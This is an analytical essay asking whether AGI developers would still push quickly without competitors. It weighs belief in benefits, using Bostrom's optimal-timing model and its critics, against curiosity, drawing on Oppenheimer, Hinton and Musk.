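# Would developers build AGI quickly with no competitor? Mission, curiosity and ambition as drivers of speed

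## What it means to push quickly without a rival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition, under which AGI is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A few frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models of their day, are working quickly to build AGI.

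Some of the people developing AGI think it could go very badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The usual reason given for not slowing down is that it would do no good, because others would carry on. That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

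Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a longer version of this argument. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now separates the precautions it expects to take "regardless of what any other company does" from more ambitious measures, which it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining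 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed it, since 2025, to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

Bessent sees China as the rival, and Anthropic sees any developer with weaker safeguards as one. Rodriguez describes ordinary commercial rivals, who can use every week that a company holds back to release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international way of slowing development, in which they say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. These arguments all concern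 what happens when one developer slows and the others do not, so they leave open what a developer would do if there were no others.

The opposing claim is that some reasons for speed do not depend on rivals, so many founders and researchers would push quickly anyway. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives both kinds of reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks halting AI development is undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, because AI will bring "great benefits", and because he believes people can build it safely. The benefits would be just as attractive without the authoritarian states. His confidence about safety weakens a reason to wait but is not itself a reason to hurry. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes an argument that does not depend on a competitor.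 The post holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably break the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart.

### Kinds of motive

A *competitive motive* is a reason to go fast that exists only because someone else is trying too. A shopkeeper would like to close at six but stays open until eight because the shop across the road does. If the other shop shuts for good, he goes home at six. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI by its motive, saying that an actor races if its main goal in making decisions is to get to AGI faster than other actors. They write that the case for racing rests on several assumptions, including that somebody else is racing or soon will be, and that without this assumption there is no urgent need to race.

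A *non-competitive motive* for speed is one that would remain if nobody else were trying. A woman building a ramp before her father comes home from hospital in a wheelchair is in a hurry even though she has no rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the benefits of AGI as a separate argument for speed that also doesn't depend on a rival. If AGI that does what people intend would greatly improve human welfare, then, other things being equal, it is better to have it earlier.

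A *positional motive* is a wish that someone can meet only by being ahead of others, such as a climber's wish to be the first person up an unclimbed mountain. This motive is hard to classify because the climber can have it without any actual competitor, but it makes him hurry only if one might turn up. If he permanently held the only permit to climb the mountain, he could be first at whatever pace he liked.

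Ambition can be non-competitive, like wanting enough money to retire on, or positional, like wanting to be the richest person in the country. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Edison got rich from electricity, Benz and Ford from cars, and Jobs and Gates from computers, yet none of these technologies had a winner in the sense people now have in mind for AI. Toyota and Tesla came much later and matter as much today as the pioneers' firms do. So a developer who wants wealth does not strictly need to be first, though one who wants the credit for inventing AGI probably does.

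### Which rivals disappear

"Without competition" could describe at least three different situations, and a developer might behave differently in each.

- *Foreign rivals removed*: only developers in one's own country are left, and they go on competing.
- *Present rivals removed*: one developer is left, but new ones may enter.
- *All rivals excluded*: one developer is left and no other can enter, for instance because a government has granted it the only licence and enforces the ban on everyone else.

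Even in the world without foreign rivals that Bessent's remark brings to mind, an American developer would still have strong competitors. The leading developers at the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. The 17 November ranking that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on the group's own benchmark, which covers fields from chip design to law. All three companies released new flagship models within ten days that month, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Together with Meta, they released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November and 44 in the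 year to that date, according to a count in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

The gaps between companies matter more here than their ranking. Amodei estimates that leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models usually trail them by at most a year and often by closer to six months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of his November essay. If he is right, an American developer's closest pursuer is usually another American developer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, saw it the same way. Axios reports that the race he no longer wanted to contribute to was between Anthropic and OpenAI. That race would continue without Chinese competition.

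In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes that companies within democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He treats an understanding with authoritarian governments as a separate step. He notes that some agreements among domestic companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Without foreign rivals, he would not need the understanding with authoritarian governments, but he would still have to deal with competing companies at home.

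If every other developer disappeared, at home and abroad, but anyone could start a new one, the survivor might still worry about competition. That worry would be reasonable. By Amodei's account, Anthropic has been developing AI for six years, and it now has the top model in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Newcomers could also build on "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish these models, and Axios reports that they are closing the gap with the leaders. So if a lone developer hurried under these conditions, we could not conclude that curiosity or belief in AGI's benefits was driving it, because it might be protecting its lead from future competitors.

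The competitive motive disappears completely only when all rivals are excluded. The positional motive also loses its urgency, because no one else can get there first. Any remaining haste must come from other motives. This makes it the best of the three situations for isolating the non-competitive motives, although it is also the furthest from what a developer is likely to face.

### What counts as speed

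"Speed" also has several meanings. One is how fast a developer's capabilities grow, measured by how quickly its best score rises on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both of which predate the November releases.

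How soon a developer releases a finished model is separate from how quickly it develops new ones. Anthropic made separate decisions about the two in November 2026, when it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at spotting misuse. A company can delay release without slowing development, because its own staff can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. It can also release a model to only some customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin notes that Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers.

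Pushing quickly can also mean giving safety a smaller share of staff, money, and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume, as many writers do, that racing means giving up some safety in exchange for an advantage. Outsiders find it hard to check how much goes to safety. OpenAI once committed 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems, and the two philosophers cite reports that it broke the commitment. The team disbanded in 2024. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks, but he gives no figure there.

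A developer can spend a larger share of its compute on safety and still progress faster. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and spends 10 of them on safety. It then triples its compute and doubles the safety share to 20%. Safety work now gets 60 units, six times as much, and capabilities work has gone from 90 units to 240. The company has become more cautious and has also sped up, so someone looking only at its safety budget or only at its next model would miss one of these changes.

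Pushing quickly can mean developing AGI quickly or releasing it quickly, and different motives can favor one or the other. A developer who wants AGI to cure diseases has reason to release it soon, since it will help few patients if nobody outside the company can use it. A researcher who wants to know how intelligence works gets the answer when the model works, whether or not it is released. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival cares most about what it has on sale. Without a rival, developers might therefore still develop AGI quickly but not release it quickly.

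### Why developers' own explanations settle little

Developers' own accounts of why they hurry are limited evidence of their motives, partly because people prefer flattering reasons. "Others will not stop" is flattering because it makes the speaker a reluctant participant and puts the responsibility on someone else. Wanting to cure diseases is flattering more directly. Few executives will say they want to be famous, even if they do.

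In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, reads Amodei's September essay alongside his company's commercial position. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a total potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern about risk is genuine. But because Anthropic is ahead, Amodei would benefit from a slower race whether or not he is sincere, so we cannot judge his sincerity from the essay. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, is blunter, telling Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Bores has a point about lobbying, but what a company spends to avoid one law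 is only indirect evidence of how fast it would go with no competitors.

People also have several motives at once, so even an honest explanation of why they are hurrying may not show what they would do without a rival. A developer might train a new model this winter both to keep up with a rival and to get a cancer drug sooner. If either reason would be enough on its own, he would train the model on the same day without the rival. If each reason supplies only part of his hurry, he would slow down somewhat. In both cases, he could truthfully name the rival when asked why he is hurrying.

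Founders' motives may also matter less than the organisations they build. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks that organisations converge on bringing the machine world about faster "no matter what the original goal". The comment, which thezvi reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, was made on social media and gives no examples. If roon is right, though, knowing why someone founded an AI company would tell us little about how fast the company moves ten years later.

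A developer's statements about its motives are better evidence when they could be shown to be false. Anthropic's policy includes commitments that take effect if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which amounts to a written claim that part of its present conduct depends on competitors. If the others adopted the measures and Anthropic did not, everyone could see that the claim was false. Conditional questions help for a similar reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on the November essay, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, or whether his other objections would be enough to reject it even then. Someone whose only reason for speed is competition should welcome such a pause, so anyone who would reject it has another reason. thezvi presumes that Amodei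 would reject it. A "yes" would be weaker evidence than a "no", because nobody expects every developer to stop soon and it is easy to agree to a pause that will not happen.

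## Belief in AGI's benefits and the cost of delay

The hope of curing diseases can make a developer hurry even without a rival, because patients die while they wait. If a cure for a fatal illness arrives in 2035 instead of 2030, the illness kills people in those five years whom the cure would have saved. The *cost of delay* is everything lost, including lives, for each year that AGI arrives later. It depends on how much good AGI would do and how badly people need it in the meantime.

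Amodei described these benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the central idea of Amodei's essay as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If Amodei is right, a one-year delay would postpone a century's worth of discoveries by a year. His 2026 follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about risks, including misuse, concentration of power and AI that does not do what people intend, but it ends with the words "We have no time to lose." Häggström takes this as a sign that Amodei wants to go full speed ahead, though it could also mean that people should hurry to deal with the risks.

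Someone who believes in AGI's benefits may still want to go slowly, because going faster may make a catastrophe more likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the benefits against this risk with explicit numbers. He cites Amodei's 2024 essay among his sources for what superintelligence could do for medicine. The paper shocked some readers, including Häggström, because Bostrom had spent years as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

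### The surgery argument

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up until it is fatal. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes home unharmed.

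The simplest version of his argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by taking global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and subtracting the median age, a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so if that rate never rose, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

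(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 90% risk of extinction, for example, the average person could expect 140 more years, which is still more than 40.

This calculation depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 33%. The calculation also treats a year of life in the distant future as worth the same as next year. If people discount the future at 3% a year, as Bostrom does in a later version, the limit is about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

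Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that the test shows only that life expectancy would rise at extinction risks of up to 97%, under the stated assumptions. He does not claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. He points out in the paper that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, although the flip would leave their life expectancy unchanged. His later models allow for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before.

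All of these calculations take a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An *impersonal view*, which Bostrom left for later work, also counts people who may exist in the future. The choice between these views matters more than any of the numbers in the calculations.

### How long to wait

A developer can delay launching AGI while researchers make it safer, but more people will die in the meantime. Bostrom models this tradeoff by assuming that the *catastrophe probability*, the chance that launching AGI kills everyone, falls by a fixed proportion each year.

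For an average person deciding whether to wait one more year, it is easiest to count gains and losses as shares of the 1,400-year life that a successful launch would bring. *P* is the catastrophe probability at the time, *m0* is the yearly chance of dying before AGI (1/40, or 0.025), and *m1* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007).

- Waiting makes the launch safer, so the person gains the amount by which *P* falls that year.
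- The person also gets to live through the year, which is worth 1/1,400 of a long life, or *m1*.
- But the person may die during the year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. This costs *m0* × (1 − *P*).

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in *P* > *m0*(1 − *P*) − *m1*

Bostrom does not write the rule in this form, but it follows from the formula for life expectancy in his first appendix.

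Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year. At a risk of 50%, waiting lowers the risk at a rate of about 5.3 percentage points a year, and the loss from delay is equivalent to about 1.2 points a year, so waiting is clearly better. At 20%, the figures are 2.1 and 1.9, so waiting is only slightly better. At 15%, they are 1.6 and 2.1, so launching is better. The two rates are equal at a risk of about 18.6%. A developer who starts at 20% should therefore wait about eight months, and one who starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. These waits match those in Bostrom's table.

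Small changes in the assumptions have large effects near the balance point. If we treat the 10% as a continuous rate, instead of a fall of exactly 10% over a full year, the balance point moves to 19.4% and the eight-month wait shrinks to between three and four months. The nine-year wait barely changes.

The speed of safety progress matters much more. In the table below, the waits are Bostrom's and the second column follows from the rule.

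| Risk falls each year by | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work achieves little, waiting does little to reduce the risk, so under the rule it is better to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. If safety work achieves nothing, the limit on acceptable risk rises back to the 97% of the simple test. Two developers with the same hopes for AGI and the same estimate of today's risk could therefore disagree completely about speed. The one who thinks safety research is stuck would be in more of a hurry than the one who thinks it is going well.

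Belief in the benefits also affects the answer, but only up to a point. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and under the rule a developer starting at a 20% risk would then wait eight months. If success would raise it only to 60 years, the developer would wait almost eleven years, until the risk fell to about 6%. If success would raise it to a million years, the wait would still be about five months. Bostrom admits that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, but this matters little here, because the wait depends mainly on whether the developer expects AGI to add decades or centuries to people's lives.

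The rule also gives different answers for different people. Someone with ten years left would want to launch once the risk fell to about 48%, while someone with sixty years left would hold out for about 13%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want AGI early than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, he argues, it should go faster still. (The same arithmetic applies to a developer who hopes to prolong his own life.)

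Bostrom's more elaborate models change the waits but not the overall pattern. With risk falling by 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, the waits for starting risks of 20% and 50% become 2.6 and 11.3 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, they fall to zero and 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is worth less than the last, they rise again, to about 1.1 and 8.4 years.

Even if new cures take years to reach patients, delaying AGI would still delay the cures. If hospitals need ten years to deliver them whenever AGI arrives, then launching it five years later means patients get them five years later. The lag would weaken the case for speed only if some of the preparation could happen before AGI, for example if governments used the time to build clinics and reform drug trials.

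A more serious objection is that some people might never receive the benefits. Commenters on the paper asked what would happen if only the rich got the long lives. Suppose 1% of people would live for 1,400 more years and everyone else would go on as before. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to about 54 years, and the simple test would allow a risk of up to 25%. For the other 99%, though, any risk would be a loss. Another commenter objected that the worst outcome in the model is sudden death, although a small group controlling superintelligence might treat everyone else in ways worse than death. Bostrom's figures leave this possibility out, and including it would lengthen the waits.

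### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. He advises this because he expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists.

Until AGI is available, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it in controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the safety research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then still-fast progress for about a year. After that, the easy problems run out and progress slows, first to roughly its old pace and eventually to a very low rate. A year of waiting right after AGI becomes possible therefore reduces risk much more than a year of waiting earlier or much later. For many of the initial risk levels he considers,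 the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

This also gives developers a reason to speed up beforehand. In Bostrom's model, when the decision-maker can choose both how quickly to reach AGI and how long to pause afterwards, the best plan often reaches AGI sooner than the default. In one case, AGI would take five years by default, but the best plan has the system built, tested and launched after 1.3 years.

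Safety tests would work better than a pause of fixed length, because a developer could launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails half the time. Such tests are good at spotting very dangerous systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

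Rivals affect the development of AGI and the pause before its launch differently. Bostrom thinks the time to reach AGI depends mostly on how hard the problem is and on investment, which intense competition currently drives. Developers may have more choice over the pause. A leading developer can use some of its lead to take extra precautions, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which would not take long at present. With no competitors, the developer could take the whole pause. So if belief in AGI's benefits were the only motive, removing every rival might leave development as fast as Bostrom's reasoning recommends and make the launch slower.

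The launch might never happen. In a footnote, Bostrom compares a decision-maker to a swimmer who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water, and who would balk again tomorrow. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge could find another reason to postpone it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greater when a single dominant actor controls the timing. A developer would have to depart from the rule to procrastinate like this, because the rule depends only on the current risk and the death rate, and the remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls.

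### People who do not yet exist

In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is eight months. One commenter on the paper changed the model so that people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The wait rose to 11 years, while life expectancy fell only from about 1,120 years to about 1,008.

By Bostrom's formula, waiting 11 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from about 81% to about 94%. But roughly a quarter of the people alive at the start would die during those 11 years, so an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from about 80% to about 71%. Someone who counts only existing people will therefore prefer the short wait, but anyone who also cares whether any people come after them has a strong reason to prefer the long one.

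Bostrom himself considered the other side of this comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Taking the impersonal view, he argued that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. For example, suppose human civilisation could last a billion years after AGI. Delaying AGI by ten years would lose one part in a hundred million of that future, while reducing the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point would be worth a million times as much.

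Even so, the impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which the yearly chance of such a disaster in effect replaces the yearly chance that an individual dies in determining the best time to launch. If that chance is 0.1%, and the risk from AGI again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. The 0.1% is illustrative, and a higher chance of disaster would justify a shorter wait.

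The dispute about speed is therefore partly about whether future people count. The LessWrong user habryka compared the person-affecting view in the paper to the reasoning of someone who does not want to die and does not care who else gets killed. He added that the same logic would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom had already written, in reply to an earlier comment, that he would not argue that the view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. He replied to habryka that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is true, but as habryka answered, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. By the commenter's calculation, even a modest concern for future people can lengthen a wait from months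 to a decade.

Another objection starts from Bostrom's note that his catastrophe probability could also stand for the share of people who would die in a launch. His simplest model therefore treats an 18% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen 18% of humanity. A commenter argued that nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is worse because it might leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that going out and killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. This reply suits a government deciding whether to permit AI better than it suits the developer that launches it, because without rivals the launch happens only if that developer acts.

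### Who decides

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Even Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree might be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers the approval of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. He also doubts that the model captures what people want. He expects that most people would be baffled if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks it would be a kind of paternalism to tell them that they would accept 95% if they thought clearly.

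The paper covers some of these wider preferences. An old woman might want AGI to come later for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren might want it sooner for hers, so Bostrom expects such concerns to roughly cancel out. But this argument applies only to concern for people already alive. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that people also want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that his analysis shows how different choices would serve various interests and leaves open who should decide, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation without deciding for the patient.

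Häggström does not accept this separation, although Bostrom states that his results do not support any particular policy. Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom tell his critics that the recommendations are not his own. He worries in particular about what Amodei might take from the paper, but offers no evidence that the paper has changed what any developer does.

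The question of consent is harder to avoid without competitors, because a lone developer can't argue that someone else will expose people to the risk if it doesn't launch. If it launches AGI that it believes has a 15% chance of killing everyone, it alone exposes people to that risk. Its belief that most people would benefit on average does not show that they have agreed to take the risk.

### What developers would have to believe

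Bostrom's paper shows that a person could want to move quickly even without a rival, out of concern for other people's lives. It does not show that developers are moving quickly for that reason, and Bostrom neither shows nor claims that their actual speed is the one his argument supports.

To use his rule, a developer would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, how fast safety work is reducing it and how much AGI would lengthen lives. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is not an estimate of the risk at launch, but suppose a developer used 10% as one. If the risk were falling by 10% a year, the rule would favour an immediate launch. If it were halving every year, the developer should wait about a year and a half. The first developer would look reckless and the second cautious, although they differed only in how fast safety work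 was reducing the risk.

The rule also assumes that only AGI can bring the benefits. Some commenters argued that narrower AI tools could bring large medical advances without the dangers of AGI. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. As one critic noted, he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If it is reasonably likely, the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears in his main tables.

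Many of the reasons Bostrom gives against pausing also depend on other developers. He warns that work might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, that governments might cheat on an agreement, and that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military. None of these would worry a developer that faced no possible competition. Other concerns would remain, including that better chips and algorithms could build up during a pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ended, that a temporary halt could become permanent, and that the world would stay exposed to dangers AGI might have reduced. Bostrom also fears that the power a government would need to keep every other developer out could push society towards totalitarianism. On balance, his arguments support a longer pause without rivals than with them.

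The medical argument also suggests a way to tell this motive apart from others. A developer that is hurrying because people are dying should be content to slow down if medicine starts to save them without AGI. A developer that mainly wants to know how intelligence works, or to be remembered for creating it, would have no reason to slow down after a breakthrough against ageing.

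## Scientific curiosity

Without a competitor, scientific curiosity may or may not push researchers to build AGI quickly. A researcher who wants to know whether a machine can think as well as a person has a reason to want AGI soon, much as a reader might stay up until three to learn how a detective novel ends. One who enjoys working on the problem may be happy at any pace, like someone who enjoys crosswords and would be annoyed if a friend filled one in for her.

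Curiosity can keep people working on something that hardly anyone else is trying to do. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he traces his interest to about 1965, when a school friend told him that memories might be spread across the brain like the image in a hologram. He has been thinking about how the brain works ever since. He kept working on neural networks even though, for much of that time, almost everyone in computer science thought they were nonsense and, he recalls, journals would not publish work on them.

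But researchers struggled for decades to get the technique to work well, until large datasets and cheap video-game processors became available around 2010, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Hinton's career shows that curiosity can sustain research without a race, but not that it makes the research fast.

### The pull of a result within reach

The best-known statement about this motive comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954, he testified at a hearing about his security clearance, where he had to answer for having opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces much of the testimony.

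Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although it thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Oppenheimer testified that the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't ..." Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing".

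Physicists, above all Edward Teller, then found a much better design. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could hardly imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb, which Los Alamos hurried to finish even after Germany's defeat.

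The new design did not make the hydrogen bomb any less destructive. If Oppenheimer was right, a better design was enough to weaken a moral objection to building it at all. This kind of curiosity grows as a project starts to work, so it is strongest when a dangerous technology is nearly built.

His testimony does not show the effect of curiosity alone, though, because later the same day he also gave a competitive reason why the advice would have been different. He said that with the later knowledge, the committee would have concluded that it was almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going "full steam". He was giving his own judgment about a hypothetical, and he expected some of his former colleagues to disagree.

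Oppenheimer's account of scientists building first and arguing later resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it, but Bostrom's plan depends on the pause taking place. Oppenheimer testified that after President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme in January 1950, the committee never again discussed the moral and political questions, because it regarded the policy as settled. It worked on the technical problems instead.

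### Hinton and Musk

Hinton gave a similar explanation for his own work in 2015, at a Royal Society meeting in London. He told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. According to The New Yorker, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

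This statement is better evidence than most statements about motives because it is unflattering. Hinton could have given more respectable reasons but didn't, and he didn't mention a rival either. He said he did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, when he would have been over 120, so he was not hurrying to see the finished technology. The discoveries along the way must have attracted him.

The distance may also have made the danger easier to ignore. In the Nobel interview, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. He wished he had thought about it sooner.

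Hinton later gave different explanations. When he left Google in 2023, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he had not (Fortune, 2023). This excuse concerns blame more than speed, though it resembles the competitive argument. A scientist who believes that someone else would have made his discoveries need not have hurried to make them first. In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton said that when he began, he believed AI would mostly be a force for good, and that with the same knowledge he would make the same choices again.

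These explanations can all be true. The 2025 answer is about why he started, and the 2023 remark is about how he lives with the result. Only the 2015 answer explains why he carried on while expecting harm.

Even so, curiosity did not always outweigh other concerns. Hinton left Google at 75 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which he had come to think were close. Leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a mid-career researcher.

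Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has expressed a different sort of curiosity. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he wondered whether an intelligence far greater than our own would be good or bad for humanity, and predicted that it would most likely be good. Even if it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025).

Someone who wants to see AGI needs it built within their lifetime, but not necessarily soon. Musk was 54, so he could have waited another two or three decades. If he only wanted to see AGI, he could also have left the work to OpenAI or Google, so his decision to start a competing company suggests that he wanted something more.

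Curiosity would matter more without competitors, because a developer who wants to see AGI could no longer rely on anyone else to build it. They would have to build it within their own lifetime or miss it.

### Researchers and owners

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, lists the main forces behind the race to AGI as profit, national rivalry, power, and grand visions such as curing all diseases. He places curiosity in an earlier period. The web edition describes AI as largely an academic field until about 2020, driven by the wish to understand intelligence and create it in a new form. Most researchers paid little attention to benefits or dangers and, if asked why they were doing the work, might vaguely mention new medicines or materials. Large companies then turned AI into an engineering and product business, and researchers, Aguirre writes, "are no longer in charge of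 the process."

Aguirre offers this as a summary, without data, in an essay that argues against building AGI. His date also looks a little late. In 2015, The New Yorker already described an AI "arms race" among the largest technology companies, which were hiring people with doctorates so fast that others in the field worried about losing the best academics. By then Google had bought the AI company DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis described its mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." Curiosity could be enough to motivate a researcher to work on the first step, even if the company's owners were waiting for the second.

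Hinton likewise told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that short-term profits drive the owners who fund the research, while researchers want to solve problems that interest them. He said the researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or to generate convincing videos, and do not start by asking what will happen to humanity.

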